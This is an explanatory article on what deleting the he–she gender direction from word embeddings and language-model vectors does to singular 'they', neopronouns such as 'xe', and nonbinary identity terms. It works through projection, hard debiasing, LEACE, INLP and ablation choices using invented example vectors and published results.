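# What removing a he–she direction does to singular they, neopronouns and nonbinary identity terms

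## The he–she direction and the words it leaves out

In the sentence "Alex said they were late," "they" can mean Alex or some friends Alex was waiting for. A language model, which is a program trained to predict text, has to resolve the same ambiguity using the long lists of numbers it stores for words and passages. A common way to reduce gender bias in such a model is to find the part of those numbers that separates "he" from "she" and delete it. The words used to define that difference are all masculine or feminine, which leaves open how the deletion affects "they," newer pronouns such as "xe," and words such as "nonbinary."

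### Gender as a direction

A model stores a word or passage as a list of numbers, called its representation or vector. Older models called word embeddings, of which word2vec and GloVe are the best known, give each word one fixed vector, whatever the sentence. Newer models compute a new vector for each occurrence, so "they" in the sentence about Alex gets a different vector from "they" in a sentence about a football team.

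A vector of 300 numbers is a point in 300-dimensional space, and words that appear in similar contexts lie near one another. The steps between points also carry meaning. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found in an embedding of Google News articles that the step from "woman" to "man" nearly matches both the step from "queen" to "king" and the step from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The second match reflects a stereotype rather than the words' definitions.

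The he–she direction is the line along which the vectors for "he" and "she" differ, found by subtracting one from the other. When researchers combine many word pairs, it is the line along which "he" and similar words differ most from "she" and similar words. Its two ends are the masculine and feminine poles, and every other word has a position on it. Among occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" furthest toward "she", and "maestro" and "skipper" furthest toward "he".

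Projection deletes a vector's component along a chosen direction and keeps the rest. On a town map, deleting every house's east–west coordinate would leave its north–south coordinate unchanged, and two houses that differed only in longitude would end up at the same point. Projection applies the same operation to "xe" and "table" as to "he", regardless of what the words mean. How much it changes each vector depends only on the size of its component along the chosen direction.

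### An experiment on teacher reviews

The idea goes back to a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary* (Schmidt, 2015). Schmidt trained a word2vec model with 500 numbers per word on about 14 million reviews from the website RateMyProfessors, then removed the "he" minus "she" and "man" minus "woman" directions from every word. Before the removal, the nearest neighbours of "she" included "lady", "woman", "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards, the nearest neighbour was "he", "professor" had replaced "teacher" in the list, and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth.

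The new position of "he" follows from the arithmetic, since removing the difference between two words leaves them with the same vector. The jump of "guy" is more informative because Schmidt never explicitly subtracted that word. It means that much of what had separated "guy" from "she" lay along the he–she direction.

Schmidt asked what the network of meanings in these reviews would look like without the patterns that map onto gender. To find out, Schmidt looked for masculine and feminine words that become each other's closest partners once gender is removed, such as "genius" and "goddess" or "arrogant" and "snobby". These pairs show how differently students praise and criticise men and women. Matching words this way also presupposes that a masculine word has a feminine counterpart, and vice versa, and Schmidt concedes that this treats gender differences as something like a zero-sum game.

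The title is a play on words, because "rejection" is also the mathematical name for removing one vector's component from another. Schmidt says the operation does not reject the gender binary in the sense most people mean. The method focuses on gender as a category of analysis, and its purpose is to understand the world rather than change it. The post does not examine "they". Schmidt prints the twenty nearest neighbours of "she" before and after the deletion, and "it" is in both lists while "they" is in neither. This is weak evidence of anything, because "they" in a review of one teacher may well refer to the students or the exams.

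### A line fitted on two classes

Bolukbasi and colleagues, working independently of Schmidt, used the operation to correct gender bias in embeddings. Their method, hard debiasing, removes the gender component from words that a list marks as neutral. To show why this bias matters, they describe a search for a computer science doctoral student in which two students' web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. If the embedding places computing terms closer to male names, the search engine can rank John's page above Mary's.

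Hiring is now the more pressing case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models résumés with realistic details about the employer. Interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts forbade bias. Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal vectors of four open models. For each attribute, they took the difference between the average vectors of two groups and moved every vector's position along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero, which is plain deletion, had severely impaired one family of models. The measured bias fell to under 1% in most settings and below 2.5% in all of them.

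This is a good result for the problem Karvonen and Marks set out to solve. But the edit applies at every position in the text and in every layer of the model, so it also moves a "they" in a résumé to the midpoint between male and female. Karvonen and Marks did not explore what that does, and they list nonbinary identities among the questions they left open. They could have included a third class, because they drew their directions from the dataset of *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), whose questions, where they state gender outright, give it as male, female or non-binary.

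Tests of a gender direction can force cases in between into one of two classes. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, fitted a gender direction in four language models on nine pairs such as "she" and "he", averaging each word's vectors over 6,000 sentences. To check the direction, they trained classifiers to guess the gender of 470 first names, once from the whole vector and once from the position along the direction alone. In Llama-3.1-8B both classifiers were about 75% accurate, so the direction holds most of the information this test needs. But the test labels every name "Female" or "Male" by a 50% cut in population records, including names that both men and women commonly bear.

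In three of the four models, mentioning an occupation such as "nurse" shifted the gender assigned to those ambiguous names more than the gender assigned to strongly masculine or feminine ones. A position in the middle of the line therefore looks more like an unresolved gender, which the next gendered cue resolves, than a third gender. The same may not be true of pronouns, and An and colleagues warn that their direction may underrepresent identities beyond the binary.

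Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained BERT, a model that learns by filling in blanked-out words, on 508 Dutch books. They took their gender direction from a classifier that separates the vectors of masculine words from those of feminine words with over 92% accuracy. They dropped "zij" from the word list because it means both "she" and "they". That is sensible if one wants a clean line between male and female, but it means the direction is fitted without the word that the feminine and the plural share. The classifier also has only two outputs, male and female, and by convention a vector exactly on the boundary counts as female.

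Klein and colleagues also found that masculine information was spread across many dimensions of the model while feminine information was concentrated in a few, and they concluded that the two are not opposite poles of a single dimension. Job titles without a feminine ending tended toward the masculine side. In sentences that put a woman in a male-dominated job under such a title, the title's vector fell on the feminine side only 9% of the time. If English models share any of this asymmetry, "neutral" and "masculine" may already overlap before a he–she direction is removed.

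Other researchers make the same simplification knowingly. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) describes gender as contested and multifaceted, then assumes for simplicity that a single dimension may represent it. *GKnow* (2026), a study of how stereotypes and factual gender mix inside models, covers only two genders, partly because its models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns, and it acknowledges that this contributes to the erasure of nonbinary identities. This kind of erasure, the subject of *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026), is a harm to people. It is different from "concept erasure", which refers to techniques that change all representations so that a simple classifier can no longer read a given attribute from them.

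### "They", "xe" and "nonbinary" are different problems

Singular "they" refers to one person, either because the speaker leaves that person's gender unstated or because "they" is the person's own pronoun. It is common and has the same form as the plural. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) divides the singular into a generic use ("any expert worth their salt") and a specific one ("the philosopher Judith Butler defended their stance"). In the Reddit comments used in that study, the plural is by far the most frequent. The best model classified 174 examples with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of human annotators, though it did worse on the specific singular than on the plural. So a current model can usually tell from context which "they" is meant. A word embedding has a single vector for all these uses, dominated by the plural, so it can't distinguish them.

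Neopronouns are newer third-person singular pronouns such as "xe", "ze" and "ey". They are difficult for language models because they are rare, not because they can also be plural, as "they" can. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) links their rarity in training data to lower accuracy and more frequent misgendering, which means referring to a person with gendered words that do not match that person's gender.

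Nonbinary identity terms, such as "nonbinary", "genderqueer" and "agender", name a gender other than man or woman. They are also rare, but they are nouns and adjectives, so they differ from "he" and "she" in grammar as well as gender, and a measured distance from those pronouns reflects both differences. The set of terms is also open-ended. Gender Census (2025), a volunteer-run online survey of people who do not fit solely into "woman" or "man", collected 43,096 usable responses. "Nonbinary" described 61.7% of participants and "genderqueer" 34.6%. The average participant gave about six identity words, and people typed in 11,924 different words that were not on the list. Participants were self-selected and three quarters were 30 or younger, so the percentages do not describe nonbinary people in general, but the responses still show that people use a wide variety of terms.

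Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) explain in *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* that "they" does not stand for nonbinary people as "he" supposedly stands for men. Some nonbinary people use "he" or "she", some people who use "they" are not nonbinary, and a person may go by one pronoun at work and another among friends. Of the 19 nonbinary respondents to their survey, 84.2% used "they", 26.3% "she", 15.8% "he" and 5.3% "xe"; nearly a third used more than one set. The sample is very small, but titles in the far larger Gender Census show a similar pattern, with 11.0% of participants wanting "Mr" and 5.6% "Ms".

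A model that writes "he" for a nonbinary person has misgendered that person if their pronoun is "they", but not if it is "he". Similarly, a finding about the vector for "they" does not carry over to the vector for "nonbinary".

### Three things the removal could do

The removal could push a word toward masculine or feminine words. "They" or "nonbinary" might end up closer to one group than to the other, or the edited model might start writing "he" where the text calls for "they". A word may already lean one way before the removal, so only an increase in that lean is evidence of a push. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026), a study of fiction, found that when a model treats the neutral words "person" and "people" as gendered, it treats them as masculine about twice as often as feminine. In the simplest case, the removal gives "he" and "she" the same vector, which leaves "they" equally far from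 both. A push would then have to show up against other words, such as "guy" and "lady", or in what the model writes.

The word could instead behave as noise. Dev and colleagues argue that scarce data leads models to learn "meaningless, unstable representations" for nonbinary pronouns and terms. If so, the neighbours of "xe" should have little to do with people or pronouns, its position on the he–she line should change from one training run to the next, and removing the direction should affect it no differently from any equally rare word. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) compared five neopronouns with male and female words in BERT-like models and found mostly small bias or none, except in the ALBERT models. Low bias could reflect even treatment, but it could equally mean that the models have learned too little about "xe" to show a bias.

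The remaining possibility is that the word has a distinct representation off the he–she line, which the removal misses. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on representations to test whether they contain some information, would then still detect the word's representation after the removal, and the model would still use the word correctly. For "nonbinary", the probe would have to separate the term from "man" and "woman". The test for "they" is harder, because a probe can tell "they" from "he" by the plural alone. It would have to separate the "they" that means Alex from the "they" that means Alex's friends. An ablation, which switches off or fixes part of a model to see how its output changes, would be a better test. If the model then stopped using "they" for Alex but kept using it for the friends, that would show that the model relies on the distinction.

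## What a projection does to a third word: a worked example

Part of the answer for "they" is arithmetic. A projection follows the formula

x′ = x − (x·g)g

where x is a word's vector, g is the he–she direction scaled to length 1, and x·g is the word's position along that direction. To get x·g, multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. Subtracting that much of g from x leaves a new vector, x′, whose position on the he–she line is 0. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, use the formula in this form. Geometrically, it moves every point onto the flat surface that passes through the origin at right angles to g.

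### "He" and "she" merge and "they" stays apart

The vectors below are invented and have three numbers each, while a real word embedding has about 300. The first number is the position on the he–she line. The second is something that "he" and "she" have more of than "they" does. The third is whatever sets "they" apart from both, which in a real word embedding would probably be mostly plurality. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives (1.6, 0, 0), so g = (1, 0, 0) and the projection replaces the first number with 0. The last column shows a variant that replaces it with 0.2, the midpoint between "he" and "she".

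| Word | Before | First number set to 0 | First number set to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | (1.0, 2.0, 0) | (0, 2.0, 0) | (0.2, 2.0, 0) |
| she | (−0.6, 2.0, 0) | (0, 2.0, 0) | (0.2, 2.0, 0) |
| they | (0.3, 1.0, 1.5) | (0, 1.0, 1.5) | (0.2, 1.0, 1.5) |

Before the projection, "he" and "she" are 1.6 apart. "They" is √(0.7² + 1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.93 from "he" and √(0.9² + 1.0² + 1.5²) = 2.01 from "she", so it is slightly closer to "he". Afterwards, "he" and "she" are the same point, and "they" is √(1.0² + 1.5²) = 1.80 from it, only a little closer than it was to either word before.

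Researchers often compare word vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Removing the he–she direction changes the cosine of "they" with "he" from 0.56 to 0.55, and with "she" from 0.48 to 0.55. The projection has only removed a small lean toward "he", but someone who recorded only the cosine with "she" would think "they" had moved toward the feminine pole.

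"They" remains distinct from "he" and "she" after the projection in this example because it differs from them mostly in directions other than the he–she line. A pronoun at (0.2, 2.0, 0), which differs from "he" and "she" only by sitting between them, would merge with both. "They" seems unlikely to merge this way in a word embedding, since its plural use alone should keep it distinct, but whether singular "they" would do so in a newer model is an empirical question.

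If a word's vector behaves as noise, deleting one direction should barely change it, because a random vector in 300 dimensions has, on average, 1/300 of its squared length along any given line. If "xe" loses much more than that, its vector is not random with respect to gender. Real embeddings do not spread words evenly over all directions, so it is fairer to compare "xe" with equally rare words than with a random vector.

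All this assumes that the method applies the formula to "they". Hard debiasing also adjusts listed pairs and exempts some words.

### How a push can still arise

Merging "he" with "she" does not merge every masculine word with its feminine counterpart. Add two more invented vectors, guy = (1.0, 1.0, 0) and lady = (−0.6, 1.0, 0.1). Before the projection, "they" is 1.66 from each. Afterwards it is 1.50 from "guy" and 1.40 from "lady", although it is equally far from "he" and "she". This happens because "they" was slightly closer to "guy" on the he–she line and slightly closer to "lady" on the third number, and the projection removes only the difference on the he–she line.

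The value that replaces the deleted one can also push a word toward one gender. In a language model, the layers after the edit were trained on unedited vectors. Suppose a later component treats a first number above 0.2 as masculine and one below 0.2 as feminine. Before the edit, "they" is at 0.3, on the masculine side. Setting the first number to 0 moves it to the feminine side, along with every other word in the text, including "he". Setting it to 0.2 puts every word on the boundary, where the component classifies them as neither. In a word embedding with nothing downstream, the choice between 0 and 0.2 matters much less, because it shifts every vector by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors can also adjust to the shift.

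Researchers who switch off parts of a model call these two choices zero ablation and mean ablation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives the mean version as

x′ = x + P(x̄ − x)

where x̄ is the average vector over a dataset and P keeps only the part along the chosen direction. The argument for it there is that zeroing can take a network outside the range of values it normally handles. The model then performs badly, and the deleted direction looks important even if a typical constant in its place would have done no harm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise treats zero as an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. The damage that led Karvonen and Marks to prefer the midpoint to zero fits this argument.

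How much the replacement value matters depends on how much of the model one replaces. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zero, the mean and a value resampled from another input. When the experiment replaced only the components under study, the three agreed to within seven points. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Deleting a single direction once is closer to the first case, but deleting it at every layer and every word may not be.

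Setting components to their average can do significantly more damage than setting them to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image-recognition networks.

Another problem for pronouns is choosing what to average over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes what varies across the chosen dataset and preserves what is constant in it. If a dataset contains "he" three times as often as "she" and no other pronouns, the average first number in the example is 0.6. Mean ablation then gives every word, including "they", this value, which is on the masculine side of the component that splits at 0.2. Karvonen and Marks's midpoint avoids this because it weights the two groups equally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) studies another option, a constant chosen to minimise the model's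 prediction error. Since singular "they" contributes little to the total error on ordinary text, I expect such a constant to work better for "he", "she" and plural "they" than for singular "they".

### LEACE and the limits of its guarantee

The he–she direction from two vectors separates those two vectors perfectly. With the many vectors that a newer model produces for each pronoun, a classifier may still recover gender from the other coordinates after a projection. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved this for linear classifiers. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept in the data used for fitting, and among edits of its type it changes the vectors as little as possible on average. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, write it as

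x′ = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, then rescales the space so that the coordinates vary equally and independently. P then picks out the one direction that goes with the gender label. Finally, Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

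After this edit, the average masculine vector equals the average feminine vector. The edit guarantees only this equality, which holds exactly when no linear classifier can do better than one that always gives the same answer, under any of the standard (convex) ways of scoring errors. If the data contain only "he" and "she", "they" contributes to neither average, so it could be anywhere in the space without breaking the guarantee.

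The formula still moves "they", and correlations among the fitted words determine where it goes. Suppose that the invented vectors for "he" and "she" are each the average of many occurrences. Suppose also that, across these occurrences, each extra unit on the third coordinate goes with an extra 0.5 on the first, while the second coordinate is unrelated to both. LEACE then replaces the first coordinate with 0.2 plus half of the third. The averages for "he" and "she" have 0 on the third coordinate, so both move to 0.2 on the first, as the guarantee requires. "They" has 1.5 on the third, so it moves to 0.95, almost where "he" started. If the correlation were reversed, "they" would move to −0.55, almost where "she" started.

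LEACE does this because it is designed to preserve information. "He" and "she" have the same average on the third coordinate, so the part of the first coordinate that the third predicts is not gender, and LEACE keeps it. This is an advantage for the fitted words, but "they" lies far outside their range on the third coordinate, so applying the same rule to it is an extrapolation. In this example, LEACE moves "they" by 0.65, compared with 0.3 for the plain projection, even though it minimises the average change for "he" and "she". This is an inference from the formula, and the size of the effect in a real model depends on correlations that someone would have to measure.

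Correlations can also tilt the direction that the method removes. He and colleagues show that when an attribute is associated with another variable, the attribute's direction contains some of that variable's direction. In their main example, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Erasing the tube with LEACE therefore also removed information that a linear classifier needs to diagnose a collapsed lung, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that if the attribute and the diagnosis are associated, an edit that equalises the overall averages must either lose the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the attribute readable within at least one diagnostic group.

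Their experiments use X-rays and photographs of faces, so they support the algebra but not any figure for pronouns. The algebra also applies to text. If sentences with "he" mention football more often than sentences with "she", the he–she direction includes some information about football, and removing that direction removes some of this information from a sentence about a team and what "they" did on Saturday.

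### Classes that were missing from the fitting data

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) propose four measures of these effects in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They call the set of directions attributed to a concept its subspace. Retention is how accurately a linear probe can read the concept from the subspace, and leakage is how accurately a probe can read it from what remains after removal. Purity is how poorly a probe can read another concept from the subspace, and interference is the error in reading that other concept after removal. A clean removal of gender would have high retention and purity, and low leakage and interference.

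Naowarat and colleagues applied the measures to BERT's vectors for short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions. Before any removal, a probe identified gender with 99.1% accuracy. A logistic regression classifier found a gender subspace with 99.3% retention, but leakage was still 98.7%, so the same information was available elsewhere in the vectors. A direction that predicts gender very well may therefore be one of several that do, and deleting it may have almost no effect. LEACE's subspace had the same retention but reduced leakage to 58.6%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the larger class. The gap remains because they tested on biographies that LEACE had not been fitted on. In a version of BERT further trained to predict professions, leakage after LEACE was 68.5%.

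Their speech experiment is closer to the case of an unlisted pronoun, because it tested the removal on speakers who were not used to fit it. They fitted LEACE to remove speaker identity from the vectors of HuBERT, a speech model, using recordings of 40 people, and tested it on 40 others. The removal reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying the speaker from 79.9% to 54.4%, still well above the 2.7% expected from always guessing the most common speaker. When they fitted LEACE on the test speakers themselves, accuracy fell to 2.7%.

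By analogy, an erasure fitted on "he" and "she" should leave "they" recognisable, which favours the view that "they" has a distinct representation that the removal misses. The analogy is looser for "xe", because there were minutes of clear audio for each new speaker, but there may be very little text containing a rare pronoun. The analogy also concerns what a probe can read, which may differ from what the model uses.

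Adding more classes to the fitting data helped only partly. With 1,172 speakers but only 40 deleted directions, the probe recognised 39.7% of the new speakers' samples. To bring this down to 3.7%, Naowarat and colleagues had to delete 700 of the 768 dimensions, and the error rate for recognising speech sounds rose from 12.2% to 36.6%. They expect similar trouble with any concept whose set of classes is open-ended, such as faces or languages. Nonbinary identity terms look like another such concept, since people wrote thousands of different words into the Gender Census.

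### How much other methods take

Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, deletes many directions instead of one. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict gender, delete the direction it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until new classifiers fail. They do this because, they argue, gender in word embeddings spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions, few of them as easy to interpret as he minus she. They ran 35 rounds on GloVe vectors for 7,500 masculine-leaning, 7,500 feminine-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the masculine from the feminine words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

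Ravfogel and colleagues defined the neutral class as words with a very small component along he minus she, so it can include "table" as easily as "they" and does not represent a third gender. Because the classifiers must separate neutral words from gendered ones, INLP here also removes directions that mark a word as neutral. Each round with three classes can remove up to three directions, so 35 rounds could remove up to 105. Removing 105 of 300 dimensions would take away about a third of the squared length of a vector pointing in a random direction. This rough upper figure suggests how much an unlisted word could lose for reasons unrelated to its own gender.

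Mean projection needs far fewer directions than INLP. Haghighatkhah and colleagues average the masculine vectors, average the feminine ones, and remove the direction that joins the two averages. On the two-class version of the GloVe test, one such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, about chance, and INLP took 14 rounds to match it. After mean projection, too, a neural network could still recover gender with 81.6% accuracy.

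Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared side effects that are directly relevant to unlisted words. They listed the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 randomly selected words. Mean projection changed 8 of these 120 neighbours, and 35 rounds of INLP changed 43. For 22 gendered first names, mean projection changed 24 of 66 neighbours and INLP changed 56. Of the new neighbours after INLP, 46 were not regularly spelled names. Neither test included "they" or a neopronoun.

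INLP appeared to make similarities between word vectors match human judgements better, raising the correlation from 0.373 to 0.489. But when Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied a single mean projection and then deleted 34 random directions, the correlation reached 0.478 on average. They conclude that INLP's later rounds mostly reduce the size of the space and do little more to remove gender. If so, those rounds affect "xe" much as random deletions would, and an experimenter who found "xe" degraded after INLP could not tell from that alone whether gender was involved.

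Nonlinear classifiers can still recover gender after these methods are applied. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to prevent this with two neural networks. An encoder turns the original vector into an erased one, and a decoder is trained to rebuild the original from the erased vector plus the gender label. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and any statistical dependence between the erased vector and the label. Since the label supplies gender, the erased vector should only need to carry everything else. They prove that if reconstruction were perfect and the erased vector were completely independent of the label, no classifier could recover gender from that vector, and all other information would be preserved. The proof assumes that this other information is itself independent of gender, and actual training may not achieve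 perfect reconstruction or complete independence.

On BERT's vectors for biographies, accuracy in predicting gender fell to around 56%, roughly chance, while accuracy in predicting professions stayed at about 74%. This is a clear advance for binary gender, since the best earlier nonlinear method kept only about 61% accuracy on professions when it erased gender to the same degree.

The method's effect on "they" is harder to predict than a projection's. A plain projection can never move a vector by more than the vector's own length, and anyone can calculate the change beforehand. A trained network has no comparable limit, so the only way to find out what it removes from "they" is to run it on "they". The decoder requires a label from a fixed set, which in these tests contains two genders. The encoder accepts biographies written with "they", but if the training data included none, nothing constrained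 how it encodes them. If the data included them under one of the two labels, reconstruction would favour keeping the pronoun in the erased vector, because the decoder could not recover it from the label. Simai and colleagues can also convert a vector from one gender to the other by changing the label given to the decoder, but with only two labels the decoder cannot produce a nonbinary version.

### Three classes need two directions

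Making "they" indistinguishable from "he" and "she" as well requires removing two directions, unless the three words' points lie on a single line. Otherwise the points form a triangle, and merging its corners means removing both directions of the plane it lies in. In general, Haghighatkhah and colleagues need n − 1 projections for n classes. Their three-class test uses the lines from the neutral average to the masculine and feminine averages.

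Deleting g leaves "he" and "she" at (0, 2.0, 0) and "they" at (0, 1.0, 1.5). The vector from the first point to the second, scaled to length 1, is h = (0, −0.55, 0.83). Deleting h as well puts all three pronouns at (0, 1.38, 0.92).

But h also affects words that have nothing to do with gender. If the third coordinate stands for the plural, with student = (0.1, 0.5, 0) and students = (0.1, 0.5, 1.5), the two words are 1.5 apart. Deleting g doesn't change that distance, but deleting h, which was meant to remove the difference between "they" and the gendered pronouns, reduces it to 0.83, removing almost half of the difference between the singular and the plural.

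The numbers are invented, but the same confusion is likely in any real word embedding. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) partly attributes models' trouble with singular "they" to its being rarer than the plural in training data. It therefore replaces gendered pronouns with "they" only where another expression in the text shows that the pronoun refers to one person.

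A model that gives each occurrence of a word its own vector allows a cleaner comparison. One could fit the second direction on "they" and "he" in otherwise identical sentences about one person, so that the number of people stays constant. Grammar would still interfere, because "they" takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person ("Alex was late" but "they were late"). The direction's meaning would also depend on which singular uses it was fitted on. Hartmann's specific singular, for example, covers both people whose gender the listener does not know and nonbinary people, so a direction fitted on it would mix the two. Whether to fit a third category at all is a separate dispute, but anyone who does will have to choose between these uses when selecting sentences.

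## Hard debiasing: how word lists decide the treatment of "they"

The projection in the worked example treats every word alike, but the hard debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues uses word lists to determine which words lose their gender component and which keep it because they are gendered by definition. The method also adjusts pairs such as "he" and "she" so that both are equally far from the middle. "They" is not on any of the published lists, so it falls under the default rule for unlisted words.

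### Ten pairs give one direction

The method starts from ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. Bolukbasi and colleagues used several pairs because any single pair has quirks, such as "man" also being an exclamation and a verb ("man the station"). To check the pairs, they asked crowdworkers for words that are masculine or feminine by definition, then classified each word by which member of a pair its vector was closer to. This was correct for 92% of the words using she–he and 75% using Mary–John.

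For each pair, the method subtracts the midpoint between the two vectors from both, leaving two vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions. Principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most, then finds the line that best fits all twenty vectors. This line, the first component, is the he–she direction, g. In the *Demo* for Responsibly, a software toolkit for auditing bias, the method was run on the full Google News embedding. The first component accounted for 60.5% of the variation among the pairs, and the second for 12.7%.

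Subtracting the midpoints is essential because standard principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average of its inputs. If the inputs were ten "she minus he" differences, that step would remove what the pairs have in common. The main text of the 2016 paper describes the analysis as running on the ten difference vectors, but according to a comment in the code of Responsibly, this is a mistake, because the published program centres each pair first.

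"They" has no influence on the direction, since it belongs to no pair.

### The 218 exempt words

Most words are not gendered, so Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the ones that are and treated every other word as neutral. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as "female", "husband" and "boy", then picked out the clearly gender-specific entries by hand. They treated doubtful cases as neutral. For example, they left "vest" off the list because people of every gender wear vests, although its definition mentions men. The list exempted 218 of 26,377 common words and phrases from debiasing.

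| Words | On the list of 218? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| he, him, his, himself, she, her, hers, herself | Yes | Keep a gender component |
| they, them, their, theirs | No | Neutral by default |
| xe, ze, ey | No | Neutral by default |
| transgender, nonbinary, genderqueer, agender | No | Neutral by default |
| lesbian | Yes | Keeps its gender component |
| gay | No | Neutral by default |
| actress | Yes | Keeps its gender component |
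| actor | No | Neutral by default |
| deer, viagra | Yes | Keep their gender component |

"They" therefore gets the same treatment as "doctor". This is reasonable for a pronoun that can refer to people of any gender, and follows the same reasoning as the choice for "vest". The treatment of "actor" is more questionable because it makes the masculine form the neutral one.

"Nonbinary" fits the neutral class less well. Bolukbasi and colleagues define gender-specific words as those associated with a gender by definition, and "nonbinary" names a gender. But adding it to the exempt list would only preserve whatever position it already has on the he–she line. If that position came from, say, news stories that mention nonbinary people mostly alongside women, the exemption would keep that association. The method has no treatment for a word whose gender lies off the line, but of the two treatments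 it does have, deleting the he–she component seems better for "nonbinary" too.

The 26,377 entries come from the 50,000 most frequent ones and exclude anything with capitals, digits or punctuation, so a hyphenated "non-binary" could not be among them. To cover the full vocabulary of 3 million, Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the 218 words from the rest, then used it to extend the list. Its F-score in cross-validation was 0.627, where 1 would mean that it reproduced the handmade list exactly. They report that the extended list has 6,449 words, but the file they released with their code has 1,441. In the run by Responsibly, the program neutralised 2,997,983 entries and left about 2,000 alone.

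The default can thus fail for a rare identity term. No nonbinary term counted as gendered in the classifier's training examples, but the classifier might still exempt "genderqueer" if that word's vector resembles those of "lesbian" and "female". To find out what hard debiasing did to such a word, a reader has to look it up in the particular list used.

### Neutralise and equalise

The embedding scales every vector to length 1 beforehand. For a neutral word w, the neutralise step is the projection followed by a rescaling:

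w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, so dividing by it restores the length to 1.

The equalise step applies to pairs. Let μ be the average of the two vectors, and let ν be what remains of μ after deleting its component along g. Write w_g for the component of w along g, and μ_g for that of μ. Each member of the pair then becomes

w′ = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) × (w_g − μ_g) / ‖w_g − μ_g‖

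The last fraction is a vector of length 1 along the he–she line. It equals g for one member of the pair and −g for the other, so the two members share the part ν and differ only in their direction along that line. The square root sets their distance from the midpoint so that each vector again has length 1.

A neutralised word n has no component along g, so its cosines with "he" and "she" both equal n·ν, and it is equally far from the two words. The same is true of any neutralised word, whether "they", "doctor" or "table", and of any equalised pair, such as "man" and "woman".

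Full erasure, as in Schmidt's experiment, also leaves "they" equally far from "he" and "she", but only because it merges the two. Hard debiasing keeps them apart. Responsibly's run shows how far, on a scale where feminine positions are positive:

| Word | Position before | Position after |
|---|---|---|
| he | −0.362 | −0.443 |
| she | 0.469 | 0.443 |
| men | −0.055 | −0.370 |
| women | 0.344 | 0.370 |
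| dads | 0.016 | −0.397 |
| moms | 0.314 | 0.397 |
| any neutralised word | varies | 0 |

Along the line, "he" and "she" are now 0.886 apart, slightly more than the original 0.831, so a program can still distinguish them by this coordinate. "They" is halfway between them, but so is "table", so the middle position does not mark a third gender.

The table also shows that 0 was not neutral to begin with. "Men" was already close to 0, while "women" was far on the feminine side and "dads" was slightly feminine. One possible reason is that "men" often appears in the same sentences as "women". Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed that "male" also fell on the feminine side, and speculated that phrases such as "male nurse" were responsible.

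The equalise step therefore matters more for "they" than it first appears. If someone neutralised "they" and left the gendered words where they were, "they" would sit next to "men" on the he–she line and far from "women". Equalising corrects this by moving "men" a long way out and barely moving "women". It doesn't correct exempt words that have no partner, such as "beard" and "uterus", so "they" can still be closer to some of them than to others, just as it ended up closer to "lady" than to "guy" in the worked example.

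The method worked well for its original purpose. Bolukbasi and colleagues had a program generate 150 analogies to "she is to he", and crowdworkers judged 19% of them stereotypical before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The embedding's score on a standard analogy test stayed at 57.0.

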